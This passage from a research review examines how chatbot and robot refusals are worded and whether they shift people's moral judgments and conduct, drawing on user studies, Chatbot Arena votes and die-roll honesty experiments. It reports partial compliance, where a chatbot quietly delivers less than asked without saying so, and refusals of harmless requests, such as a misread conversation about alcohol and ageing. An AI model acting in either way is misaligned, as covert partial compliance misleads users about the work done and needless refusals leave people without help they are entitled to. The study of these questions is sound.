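When the motive was harmful, people rated full compliance slightly lower and a direct refusal a full point higher. These shifts almost cancel out when averaged over all the replies, which is why the motive appears to explain so little. Zheng and colleagues, however, report that people react worse to refusals when their motive is harmful, based on the regression terms for particular pairings of reply and motive. But in their design the reply and the motive together determine another variable in the same regression, whether the chatbot treated the request correctly, so the terms must be added up before they can be interpreted.

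Still, full compliance received the highest rating even when the motive was harmful. This doesn't necessarily show that participants approved of burning evidence, because the question itself was neutral and the researchers had screened the answers for harmful content. For example, "How do vaccines work?" deserves an answer even if the person asking plans to give a misleading speech. Participants were also only imagining their motives, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in character.

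People liked full compliance most and partial compliance second. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness by 1.4 points and raised frustration by 1.1, while a direct refusal lowered helpfulness by 3.7 and raised frustration by 2.9. Zheng and colleagues count partial compliance as a kind of refusal, but the chatbot never declines, so a better term is *noncompliance*, which covers any failure to carry out a request.

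Partial compliance seems to be popular because people don't notice what is missing. Participants rated it only 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.2 points for a direct refusal. But the café owner can't learn from a seemingly cooperative reply that anything is wrong with fake reviews. By Grice's reasoning, the reply might even imply that the chatbot has no objection. If refusals do support moral norms, that benefit is lost with the kind of noncompliance that annoys people least. The question is partly hypothetical for now, since the nine language models that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom replied this way. Several of the reward models they examined, which score responses during a language model's training, ranked partial compliance last.

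### What other experiments have measured

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have asked people how wrong an act is after a chatbot refused to help with it. The user studies that Li and colleagues review measured how frustrating, useful, relevant or appropriate people found a refusal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. These votes measure preference, and someone can vote against a refusal but still come away thinking the request was a bad idea.

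Interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, suggest that a refusal might have no moral influence on people who think it rests on a misunderstanding, because they have no reason to reconsider what they were doing. Many users thought the chatbot had mistaken an innocent conversation for a risky one, and they felt frustrated, insulted or watched. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot treated this as a request for medical advice and told the user to see a doctor.

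Studies of robots come closer to testing whether refusals change what people judge permissible. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 54 people read ten scenarios in which someone gives a robot an unsafe command. The robot complied, refused out of concern for the people it might hurt, or refused and proposed something safer. Participants rated, among other things, how appropriate and trustworthy the robot was and how much blame it deserved, but they did not rate the command itself.

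Hanson and colleagues had 97 participants watch someone tell a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman, then rate how wrong the request was from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 4.7 for an empty cup, 5.4 for a cup of water and 6.5 for hot coffee. Participants then watched the robot refuse in four different ways and chose the refusal they preferred, but they did not rate the request again. A second rating would have shown whether their views had changed, but not which refusal had changed them, because everyone saw all four.

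Two experiments on sexism measured attitudes before and after a robot spoke. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (2021), Winkle, Melsión and colleagues showed 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15 a video in which a robot with a female voice encouraged girls to study robotics and a young man insulted it. The robot then either said "I won't respond to that", argued that mixed teams make better robots, or insulted him back. Before and after the video, the pupils rated how much they agreed that girls find computer science harder than boys do.

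*Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises the outcome as limited evidence of a change. Boys agreed less with the statement after seeing the robot argue, but this result did not reappear when Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the study with 225 adults in the United States, Sweden and Japan, in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*. The statement is also a stereotyped claim of fact, not a moral judgment. The control condition in the pupils' study, "I won't respond to that", was itself a bare refusal to engage, so the study could show whether an argument has more effect than a bare refusal, but not whether a bare refusal has more effect than silence.

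### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers can't ethically require people to ask for something those people think is immoral, but they can give them the opportunity. Suppose participants run an imaginary café in an online game that pays them more if their café gets good reviews. A chatbot is available to help with menus, advertisements and anything else. Some players will ask it for fake reviews without being told to, and nobody outside the game will read those reviews.

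When a player asks, the software picks one of five replies at random. Four of them combine two separate choices, whether the chatbot helps and whether it objects:

| | Writes the reviews | Doesn't write them |
|---|---|---|
| **Says that fake reviews are wrong** | Objects but complies | Refuses and objects |
| **Doesn't mention right or wrong** | Simply complies | Refuses without a reason |

The fifth reply is an error message. Like a refusal, it leaves the player without reviews, but few people would take a software fault as approval or disapproval, so it is a better baseline than a chatbot that receives the request and doesn't reply.

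Comparing the table's rows would show the effect of the moral objection, and comparing its columns would show the effect of withholding help. If players who heard a refusal with an objection judged fake reviews more harshly than players who saw the error message, the refusal would have strengthened the norm. If those two groups gave the same ratings and only the players whose chatbot complied without objecting became more lenient, the refusal would only have avoided the harm that compliance does to the norm.

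Adding a group that hears a longer objection with reasons may not be a priority, because Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* that people followed a chatbot's moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. It would be more useful to add a group that believes the same refusal comes from a human assistant, a comparison missing from the robot studies.

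The main question should be how wrong it is for *a café owner* to post fake reviews. Players could answer it a week before the game, among about 20 other acts to keep them from guessing the purpose, then right after the game and again two weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) shows that this schedule is workable. That experiment compared chatbots that argued about morality with neutral conversations, and 47 of its 53 participants returned for a follow-up. Players should also estimate how many café owners post fake reviews and predict how most other players would judge it, with a small payment for a correct prediction. A last round of the game without the chatbot would show whether players write fake reviews themselves.

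The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. If the true effect were 0.65, as in the rough estimate from the cash-box experiment, 38 people per group would be enough. But that experiment compared a refusal with a question that may have pushed ratings the other way, so the difference between a refusal and an error message could easily be much smaller. An effect of 0.2 would require 400 people per group, or 2,000 in total. The ratings from the week before account for much of the variation between people, so adjusting for them would reduce this number. If they correlated at 0.7 with the later ratings, around 1,000 people would be enough. All of them would have to be players who asked for fake reviews, so if only one player in four did, the researchers would have to recruit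 4,000. The result would apply only to people willing to ask, although they are the ones who hear refusals in ordinary use.

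## How refusals are worded and how listeners take them

The refusals most people hear come from chatbots, which speak more fluently than Pepper did in saying "'steal' is forbidden action" and usually add a moral reason. A refusal's wording determines how much a listener can learn about a norm, and may also make the listener less willing to learn it.

### What chatbots say when they refuse

To describe current refusals, Li and colleagues coded the 3,200 replies that their 16 models gave to 200 harmful prompts. Their coding has three layers:

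- what the model did, which was to deliver all, part or none of what the user asked for (a model that announced a refusal and then wrote the text anyway counted as complying);
- what reason it gave for not complying, if any: a lack of ability, its provider's rules, or something wrong with the act itself;
- how it worded the refusal, including whether it was explicit and whether it came with any of 11 other features, such as an apology, a criticism of the request or an offer of different help.

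Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand, and the language model GPT-5.5 then coded all of them. On the hand-coded refusals, GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers about the reason for the refusal 94% of the time. It agreed less often on subtle features, such as whether a reply implied that another course of action would be morally better (81%).

The 16 models failed to comply with 77% of the prompts. They gave an ethical reason in 70% of those replies, no reason in 23%, their provider's policy in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%. Most of the refusals without a reason came from three older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and two versions of Llama 3.1 gave none in 68% and 77% of theirs. If all 16 models refused about equally often, the other 13 gave an ethical reason in at least 80% of their refusals.

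However, that category covers any reply that points to harm, impropriety or illegality, so it includes some that are not moral objections in the strict sense. For example, a chatbot that says only that fake reviews are illegal is reporting a law.

The refusals were also blunt. Nine in ten were explicit, only 3% explained before refusing, and none contained a hedge. The models made up for this mainly by offering other help, with 55% of refusals offering help with something else and 39% going straight on to provide a safer alternative. Apologies have almost disappeared. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models of early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while their models of early 2026 apologised in 0 to 4%. Li and colleagues don't know whether the developers intended this or it is a side effect of training for something else.

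They think it matters because of *face*, the self-image a person claims in conversation. In the politeness theory of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, people want others' approval (positive face) and the freedom to act without interference (negative face). A refusal threatens both. People who refuse a friend usually apologise or make excuses, giving up a little of their own face to protect the friend's. Chatbots now seldom do this, and by criticising the request they make the user lose face instead.

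The models were gentler in replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm than elsewhere, but about 40% of their refusals of these prompts still presented the act as wrong. British clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. Sympathetic refusals can also imply a judgment. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues suspect that users hear such advice as a diagnosis, but they didn't ask any users.

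Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, reached a similar view of chatbots' tone through discourse analysis, the close study of how language expresses attitudes and relationships. She found that chatbots tended to begin refusals with an apology and then treat the request as a more serious moral matter, advising the user about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic hardly ever apologise, so their users now mostly get the moral advice without the apology.

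### Four reasons for the same refusal

The café owner's chatbot could refuse to write her five fake reviews in any of the ways that Li and colleagues distinguish.

| Reason given | What the chatbot might say | What she can learn about fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Perhaps that something is wrong with them, but she has to guess |
| Lack of ability | "I have no way of posting reviews." | Nothing, and she may think it would otherwise have helped |
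| Policy | "My provider's rules don't let me write these." | That one company doesn't want its product to write them |
| Ethics | "Fake reviews deceive the people who rely on them." | That they are wrong, for a reason that applies to her too |

Only the ethical reason states a norm for café owners, but it also threatens her face the most, because it puts responsibility for the refusal on the person who asked. An excuse about ability puts it on the speaker, and an appeal to policy puts it on an outside authority. A developer may therefore have to choose between refusals that support a norm and refusals that users like.

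None of the four includes a direct statement about what other people think. She can only infer general disapproval from the chatbot's opinion. If Bicchieri is right that people's behaviour depends more on what they believe their group thinks than on their private moral views, a chatbot might have more influence by adding, if it is true, that most diners feel cheated when they learn that a review was fake.

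A bare refusal is even more ambiguous from a machine than from a person. A person who refuses on principle can usually do the thing but won't. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, point out that the line between unable and unwilling is less clear for a robot, since its designers may have made it unable to act unethically. "I can't" could then mean any of the reasons in the table. People seem to want the moral reason stated. Hanson and colleagues conclude from participants' choices in the experiment with the cup and the sleeping woman that robots should consistently mention the norm when they refuse, even when they also lack the ability to do the task.

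Moral reasons can differ in whom they bind. Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, built a system that draws on Confucian role ethics, in which people's duties come from their relationships with one another. The software stores who stands in which relationship to whom, along with rules such as one that forbids teachers to give answers to students who are sitting an exam. When someone asks for a forbidden action, it looks up the rule and fills in a template. A student who asks for the answer to question 7 can hear four different refusals:

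- the robot cannot give the answer;
- it cannot because the student is taking an exam;
- it cannot because a good teacher should not give a student answers;
- it cannot for both of these reasons.

The researchers showed 120 people videos of such refusals in an exam room, an office, a machine shop and a conference room. They measured how much people trusted the robot, how confident they were that they understood it and how intelligent it seemed. They conclude that the best kind of reason depends on the listener, so a robot would need fairly detailed information about that person.

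They didn't measure what people thought of cheating, but the two reasons should affect those views differently. The duties of a good teacher apply to the teacher, so a student could accept them completely and still ask a classmate for the answer. The fact that the student is sitting an exam is a reason not to ask anyone. Likewise, a rule that reviews should come from real customers applies to the café owner, while a rule about what a responsible assistant does applies only to the chatbot.

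### Matching the rebuke to the offence

Jackson, Wen and Williams expected people to want the harshness of a machine's objection to be proportionate to the offence. In their videos, Pepper teaches two students to play the board game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper for a hint about how to win or asks it to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper either mildly asks whether the student is sure about making the request or gives a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each of the 58 participants watched all four combinations of request and reply and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

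Participants thought the rebuke was about right for the wallet and far too harsh for the hint (Bayes factor about 89,000). They thought the question was about right for the hint and perhaps too mild for the wallet, though the evidence for that was weak (Bayes factor 2.7). Pepper became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the student who wanted a hint. Being too mild did not have this effect, so Jackson and colleagues advise designers to err on the gentle side. They also worry that a very polite reply to a flagrantly immoral request could imply tacit approval, which would be a reason not to make refusals too gentle.

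Participants also rated how permissible it would be for Pepper to comply. Jackson and colleagues predicted lower ratings after the rebuke than after the question, but the wording made no meaningful difference. The data were about five times more probable if the ratings depended only on the request than if they also depended on Pepper's reply. The rebuke changed how much people liked the robot but not what they thought it should do, which suggests that liking a refusal and being persuaded by it are different outcomes.

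However, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Everyone rated each request twice, once after each reply, and someone who has just called searching a wallet impermissible will probably give the same answer a few minutes later. Those who heard the rebuke first may still have had it in mind when they rated the milder version. Comparing only the first video each person watched would avoid both problems, but it would leave about 15 people for each combination, too few to reliably detect an effect much smaller than d = 1.

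Pepper also objected in both versions. Neither the mild question nor the rebuke suggests that Pepper is willing to comply, which is how Jackson and colleagues explain why their result differs from those of the earlier experiments on clarification requests. Perhaps people respond to whether a robot objects, not how strongly. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group that heard no objection.

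This result is awkward for a formula that Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, proposed for choosing a robot's response to an offence. A response gains moral value by correcting people's views of how serious the offence is, and it loses social value by embarrassing the offender. For each listener *i*, the moral value is

|*S*ₐ − *S*ᵢ| − |*S*ₐ − *S*꜀|

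where *S*ₐ is the real severity of the offence, *S*ᵢ is how severe the listener currently thinks it is, and *S*꜀ is the severity that the response conveys. One version adds a further penalty for conveying the wrong severity. The social cost for each listener is the face threat in the response multiplied by how much the offender cares about that listener's opinion.

Suppose fake reviews rate 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the café owner thinks they rate 2. A reply that conveys a 6 cuts her error from 4 to 0, so its moral value is 4 − 0 = 4. If its face threat is 3 and the owner's concern for her image counts as 1, the total is 4 − 3 = 1, which makes the reply better than silence. A furious reply that conveys a 9 would leave her with an error of 3, so its moral value is only 4 − 3 = 1, and it would embarrass her more. If an employee who already thinks fake reviews rate 6 is also listening, the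 accurate reply teaches the employee nothing but doubles the owner's embarrassment, and its total falls to 4 − 6 = −2. By this formula, the chatbot should correct her only when her staff can't hear.

The moral part of the formula assumes that listeners come to think an offence is as serious as the response implies. Jackson and colleagues asked participants how serious the student's offence was, and the answers didn't depend on whether Pepper questioned or rebuked the student. If that is typical, extra harshness does social harm and has no moral benefit.

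Wen and Williams call their model naive and list several things it leaves out. Harshness may comfort a victim or make a lesson more memorable, and in Confucian ethics a rebuke can help an offender develop a "heart of shame". But a robot that gave these benefits too much weight might start looking for opportunities to shame people in public. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) think a choice between harsh and mild suits only extremely serious or trivial offences, and that robots should borrow the many small strategies people use to soften criticism. *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses quantitative and qualitative methods to reassess the group's earlier proposal of "bounded proportionality", under which a robot matches its response to the offence only within limits.

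The right degree of harshness might also depend on who is speaking. Pepper has a feminine voice and, in the researchers' view, a feminine shape, so Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, repeated the Battleship study with a smaller robot, Nao. They named it Bob or Alice, gave it a matching voice, and varied whether a man or a woman made the request. The 118 participants again found the rebuke too harsh for the hint, and this time there was clear evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet.

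The results on gender are more complicated. Men seemed to like the male robot more after it rebuked someone and the female robot less. Women preferred a robot that refused someone of its own apparent gender. Participants of both genders found the robot too polite when it refused a man. These patterns are plausible, but the design crosses five factors, which gives 31 main effects and interactions for each of four outcomes. About six of those 124 tests would reach significance by chance even if nothing had any real effect, and in several of the reported interactions, no two conditions differed significantly. The study did not measure permissibility, so it can't show whether a male robot's rebuke has more moral influence than a female robot's.

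### When people want the answer themselves

The participants in these robot studies watched a machine refuse somebody else. People who make the request themselves have more to lose and seem harder to please. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than replies that gave some information or pointed them elsewhere. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues' participants, who imagined asking for something, gave direct refusals low ratings.

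The largest body of evidence on real requests is Pasch's analysis of votes on Chatbot Arena, where users judge replies to their own prompts and can declare a tie. He separated refusals from replies that mention a concern but still attempt the task, and sorted both by whether the concern was ethical or technical.

| Reply | Share of all votes won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
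| Ordinary answer | 36% | |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worst because they seem moralising or paternalistic. Users may accept that a model can't look up today's gold price, but resent being judged for what they want.

Technical refusals could win more votes than ethical ones for a simpler reason, even if no users minded moral judgment. When a model refuses on ethical grounds and its rival answers, the rival has usually given the user what they asked for. But if a model refuses because it can't look up the gold price, a rival that gives one may have made it up, and some users will notice. Pasch also classified refusals by their motive, not their wording. His example of an ethical refusal is a model that responds to a question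 about hacking by apologizing and saying it can't help. Li and colleagues would call that a bare refusal, because it contains no moral reason that could annoy anybody.

The caveats make a better test, because those users got an attempt at an answer along with the moral comment. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the replies, an ethical caveat lowered the chance of winning by 7 percentage points and a technical caveat by 10. An ethical refusal lowered it by 37 points and a technical refusal by 21. Users therefore didn't punish moral comments more than technical ones when the model still tried to help. Most of their displeasure with ethical refusals seems to come from not getting the answer. For the "objects but complies" combination in the proposed café experiment, this suggests that a chatbot could voice a moral objection, write the fake reviews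 anyway, and remain fairly popular.

Wording still made some difference. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a 9-point higher chance of winning, and those that matched the prompt's topic more closely by one standard deviation had a 1.6-point higher chance. Longer refusals tend to contain both explanations and alternatives, so this doesn't show which of the two users valued. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that users mainly prefer refusals without moral reasons.

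Users also chose ethical refusals slightly more often when the request was clearly harmful, but still rarely. Refusals won 11% of the votes on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and 7% on prompts it didn't flag. The unflagged prompts made up 70% of those that drew an ethical refusal, and some were about jokes or cheating in video games.

Participants in *When Robots Say No* reacted in almost the opposite way. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in a robot that obeyed an unsafe command at 2.8 on average, compared with 6.1 for a robot that refused out of concern for people and 6.2 for one that refused and suggested something safer. The commands were obviously risky, such as lifting a crate above the robot's rated capacity, and the participants had no interest in having them carried out. Most participants were between 18 and 24 and lived in Ukraine, so the exact numbers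 may not hold elsewhere, but age and nationality probably don't explain such a large contrast with Chatbot Arena. People appear to approve of refusals when the danger is plain and somebody else is asking, but to dislike them when they wanted the answer themselves.

### Could a moral refusal backfire?

People's dislike of moral refusals would be more worrying if it made them more lenient towards the refused act or more likely to do it. Two lines of psychological research suggest how this could happen.

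Jack Brehm's *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) argues that when people feel someone is threatening a particular freedom, they become motivated to restore it. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more, or belittle whoever tried to forbid it. The café owner might never have considered whether she is entitled to write her own reviews until a chatbot tells her she isn't, and she might then start looking for reasons why she is. The theory predicts that "you shouldn't ask me that" will provoke more resistance than "I have no way of posting reviews", which doesn't challenge her right to do anything. But a refusal to help might cause less reactance than an order or a ban, because it takes little freedom from her when she could write five reviews herself in ten minutes.

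Reactance should be strongest when people think the restriction is illegitimate, for instance when a model won't help them get around an unjust or absurd rule. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* describes this pattern of refusal.

In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), Monin, Sawyer and Marquez studied a different source of resentment. They gave some participants a task with a racist slant, a burglary case in which the clues pointed to a Black suspect. Participants then learned about someone who had refused to do the task on principle. Those who had done the task themselves disliked this rebel, while those who had only observed did not. A further experiment suggested that participants expected the rebel to look down on them. In another, participants no longer rejected the rebel if they had first described a trait or value important to them, presumably because this made their self-image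 secure enough to withstand the implied criticism.

The difference between participants and observers resembles the one between Chatbot Arena users and the people who rated the unsafe robots. But the Arena users may have voted as they did only because they didn't get what they asked for, not because they felt reproached. Monin's account also may not apply to machines. His rebels were ordinary people in the same position as the participants, so their refusal showed that the participants could have refused too. A chatbot gives up nothing when it refuses to write fake reviews, and the café owner may not believe that it can look down on her. On the other hand, a chatbot that gives an ethical reason tells her outright that what she wants is wrong, whereas Monin's rebels reproached the participants only by implication.

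Researchers have tested some parts of the backfire hypothesis with machines. Ghazali and colleagues (2019) measured how a persuasive robot's social cues affected people's reactance, liking, trust and compliance, although persuading someone is different from declining a request. The Battleship studies show that a disproportionate rebuke makes a robot less likeable. The 2019 Battleship study provides a little evidence against a full backfire, since the rebuke made compliance seem neither more nor less permissible than the mild question did. But its participants were observers, who by Monin's account have no reason to feel reproached.

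The café experiment could test the hypothesis on people who made the request themselves, if it varied the reason for the refusal and asked players how angry they felt. If the hypothesis is right, players who hear an ethical reason should be angrier than those who are told the machine is unable to help, and the angriest should judge fake reviews most leniently. Players who are already lenient may be the ones who get angry, so the experiment would need their ratings from the week before.

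Monin's last result also suggests a remedy to test. Half of the refusals could begin by acknowledging something good about the player's aims, for example that it makes sense to want more people to hear about a new café. Li and colleagues found that current models rarely open refusals this way.

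## Whether protests and honest advice change what people do

Ratings and votes can't show whether a refusal changes what people do. The café owner might resent a refusal and still drop her plan, or she might agree with it and write the fake reviews herself. Only a few experiments have given people a real chance to act after a machine protests or offers moral advice. In the best known, a robot begs people to spare a tower of cans.

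### The robot and its tower

Briggs and Scheutz, roboticists at Tufts University, describe the experiment in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014). Participants thought they were testing how well Nao, a small humanoid robot, understood speech. They had to make it knock down towers of aluminium cans, one red, one yellow and one blue. Knocking down one tower completed the task, but the instructions said that knocking down more would test the system better. Before they began, participants saw the robot put the last can on the red tower and express pride in it.

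The robot obeyed every command from one group but protested when participants in the other group told it to knock down the red tower. At the first command it pointed out that it had just built that tower, and at the second it said, "Please, I worked really hard on it." At the third it said "Please, no", knelt, put its head in its hands and made sobbing noises. If the participant gave the command a fourth time, it shuffled to the tower with its head down and knocked it over.

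When the robot didn't protest, every participant had it destroy the red tower. When it protested, about half of participants left the tower standing, and people felt less comfortable giving the order. Comparison with the control group makes it fairly clear that the protest caused this large change in behavior.

But the robot obeyed in the end, so its protest wasn't a refusal, and it never said that destroying the tower was wrong. Participants who gave in also lost nothing, because they could knock down the other two towers, whereas the café owner loses her five reviews if she gives in.

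### Sympathy or belief?

People might have spared the tower because they felt sorry for the robot, or because the protest convinced them that destroying someone's work is wrong. Only the second would be a change in a moral norm.

Sympathy alone can affect how people treat robots. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* quotes the researcher Wieringa as saying that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that can pretend to be distressed. It also mentions an experiment in which people were less inclined to hit a robot with a hammer if it had a backstory about its personality and experiences. A backstory contains no argument about hitting robots, so it probably worked through sympathy.

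Two follow-ups to the tower experiment removed features that might attract sympathy. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, found that a humanoid appearance did not significantly change what people did. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, then removed the robot's voice. For 21 students, Nao protested aloud as before. For another 21, a laptop beeped and displayed the same words, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. Eight students left the tower standing when the robot spoke, and 11 did when the protest appeared on the screen.

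That difference is well within what chance would produce, but with so few people, the experiment can't show that speech and text work equally well. Briggs and colleagues suggest that speech may be slightly more effective, but text did better in their own counts. People held back about half the time after a written protest, which is the more useful result for chatbots. The experiment had no new group without a protest, so attributing the restraint to the protest relies on the earlier finding that nobody spares the tower unprompted.

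Participants who spared the tower also gave their reasons. Of the six who answered after hearing the spoken protest, four mentioned the robot's emotional display and two its reluctance. Of the eleven who had read the protest, ten mentioned the robot's reluctance and one its crying posture. So a sobbing voice isn't necessary, and many people will stop just because the robot expresses reluctance. But people can respect that reluctance without thinking it's wrong to destroy the tower.

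Briggs and colleagues think people respond to the justification the robot gives, but concede that they would need one group in which the robot refuses without giving a reason and another in which it objects without showing emotion. To test whether a norm had changed, the experimenter could also ask participants, after the robot has left the room, to clear away whatever cans they like. Someone who thinks the tower deserves respect should leave it alone, while someone who only wanted the robot to stop crying has no reason to.

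### Measuring lies without catching liars

Sympathy for the machine is much less of a problem when the machine has nothing at stake. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013) introduced the die-roll method, in which participants roll a die in private, report the number and earn more for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular person who reports a six is lying. But an honest group should average close to (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5, so a much higher average shows that some of its members lied.

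Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, used this method to study advice. They had 367 people write advice encouraging future players either to report honestly or to report the highest number. They then trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on these texts and had it write advice of both kinds. After screening out incoherent texts, they kept 20 of each kind from the human writers and 20 of each kind from GPT-J.

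Another 1,817 people read one of these texts, or no advice, and rolled a die. Each point was worth 50 pence, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants. Some of those who read advice knew whether a human or an AI had written it. Others knew only that the two sources were equally likely. When these people guessed the source, 401 out of 803 were right, which is no better than chance.

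With about 200 people in each group, an honest group's average would fall between 3.26 and 3.74 about 95% of the time. The group without advice averaged 3.98, so some of its members must have lied. To estimate how many, suppose that a share *p* of people report a six whatever they roll, and everyone else is honest. The average is then

6*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*) = 3.5 + 2.5*p*

Setting this equal to 3.98 gives *p* = 0.48 / 2.5, or about 19%. The table applies the same calculation to the groups who didn't know the source of their advice.

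| Advice | Average report | Share lying, if every liar reports a six | Actual share of sixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 19% | 21% |
| Be honest (AI) | 4.00 | 20% | 22% |
| Be honest (human) | 3.92 | 17% | 19% |
| Lie (AI) | 4.59 | 44% | 32% |
| Lie (human) | 4.58 | 43% | 39% |

The last column shows that the assumption is too simple. If 19% of the group without advice had reported a six whatever they rolled, and one in six of the rest had rolled one, about 33% of the reports would have been sixes, but only 21% were. Many people must have told smaller lies, such as turning a two into a four, so the true share of liars was probably higher than 19%.

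Advice to lie raised the average report by 0.6 points, worth about 30 pence, whether it came from a human or an AI. Advice to be honest from either source made almost no difference. Telling people where the advice came from also changed nothing, and those who knew an AI was advising them to lie still reported an average of 4.61.

### Why honest advice may do less

When lying pays, people already have a motive to lie. Leib and colleagues suggest that advice to lie also gives them a justification, so they can take the money and still think fairly well of themselves. Following advice to be honest means giving up the money for a rule they already knew.

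However, honest advice could lower the average by at most 0.48 points, from 3.98 to 3.5, while advice to lie could raise it by as much as 2.02 points, to 6. The AI's advice to lie had about 30% of its maximum possible effect. If honest advice had also had 30% of its maximum effect, the average would have dropped by less than 0.15 points. The experiment could easily have missed a drop that small, since the 95% confidence interval for the AI's honest advice runs from a drop of 0.28 to a rise of 0.31. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required around 1,800 people in each group.

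Honest advice could have removed up to about half of the lying without the experiment detecting it, so the result doesn't show that such advice is useless. However, the other groups who read honest advice showed no sign of such an effect, with averages ranging from 3.87 to 4.07.

The asymmetry matters for refusals because an ethical refusal resembles honest advice. When a chatbot tells the café owner that fake reviews are deceptive, following its advice means giving up a benefit because of a rule she has probably heard before. If it writes the reviews without objecting, it is closer to an adviser who says that lying is fine. If the pattern carries over, refusals would do little to improve people's behavior, but compliance could make it worse. Refusing would then be worthwhile mainly because it avoids giving people an excuse. The cautious reading of the cash-box experiment leads to the same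 conclusion.

Refusals might do better than honest advice did in the die game, for two reasons. First, most of the players would have been fairly honest anyway, whereas everyone who hears a refusal to write fake reviews has already asked for some, so there is more bad conduct to prevent. Second, a refusal withholds help. Nobody needs help to misreport a die roll, but the café owner now has to write the reviews herself. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) reports that people behave less honestly when they can delegate a task to an AI, so withholding help could matter a good deal. If she gave up because of the extra work, though, that wouldn't count as normative influence.

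### Did the advice change perceived norms?

Unlike most of the robot studies, the die experiment also asked people about social norms. After reporting their number, participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate, how common and how justifiable it was to report a higher number than the one rolled. These are the averages for people who knew the source of their advice:

| Reporting a higher number is... | After advice to be honest | After advice to lie |
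|---|---|---|
| Appropriate (injunctive norm) | 26 | 34 |
| Common (descriptive norm) | 67 | 76 |
| Justifiable | 28 | 41 |

Whether the advice came from a machine or a person again made no significant difference. This is some of the best evidence that a machine's moral advice can affect perceived norms as much as a person's can. But the study compared honest advice with advice to lie, so the whole gap could come from advice to lie weakening the norm rather than honest advice strengthening it. The cash-box experiment had the same problem.

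Leib and colleagues are also cautious about causes, because they asked these questions after people had reported their numbers. The advice may have changed people's view of the norm, which then led them to lie. Or people may have lied because the advice gave them an excuse, and afterwards persuaded themselves that everyone does it. Asking half of the participants before they rolled could help separate these explanations, but it would also make everyone in that half think about honesty first.

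People who thought lying was more common or more justifiable reported higher numbers. Once the analysis accounted for those two beliefs, how appropriate people thought lying was made no clear difference. Under Bicchieri's theory, beliefs about what others approve of should matter as much as beliefs about what others do, but here they seem to have added nothing. "Appropriate" and "justifiable" are close in meaning, so the question about justification may have captured the same belief better.

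### Robots that encourage honesty

GPT-J was a weak model even in 2023, and its advice was only text on a screen. A robot that speaks might have more authority. In 2021, Kim, Wen and colleagues, in *Robots as Moral Advisors*, had a Nao robot introduce a die game by video and then give one of three kinds of advice, each based on a different ethical theory:

- *rule* advice, from deontology, said that cheating to maximize the bonus is morally wrong;
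- *identity* advice, from virtue ethics, said that it "will make you a cheater";
- *role* advice, from Confucian ethics, said that a good member of the Mechanical Turk community would not cheat at other workers' expense.

A control group heard no such advice. The 199 participants threw a virtual die on an outside website, so the researchers couldn't see the results. The payment rose in 20-cent steps from 10 cents for a one to 90 cents for a five, and a six paid nothing.

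If everyone were honest, about 17% of people should report a five. In the control group, which heard no advice, 35% did. The share was 38% among people given advice about rules, 48% for identity and 43% for roles. All three figures were higher than the control group's, but none differed significantly from it. Kim and colleagues see preliminary signs that advice about rules works better than the other two kinds.

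Two features of the design make this null result less surprising. First, each group had only about 50 people. Even if one kind of advice had stopped all the cheating, cutting the share of fives from 35% to 17%, a comparison of this size would have failed to detect the effect roughly four times in ten. Second, the robot warned every group, including the control group, that cheating would leave less money for the next participant. The experiment therefore tested whether one more sentence helps after a robot has already discouraged cheating.

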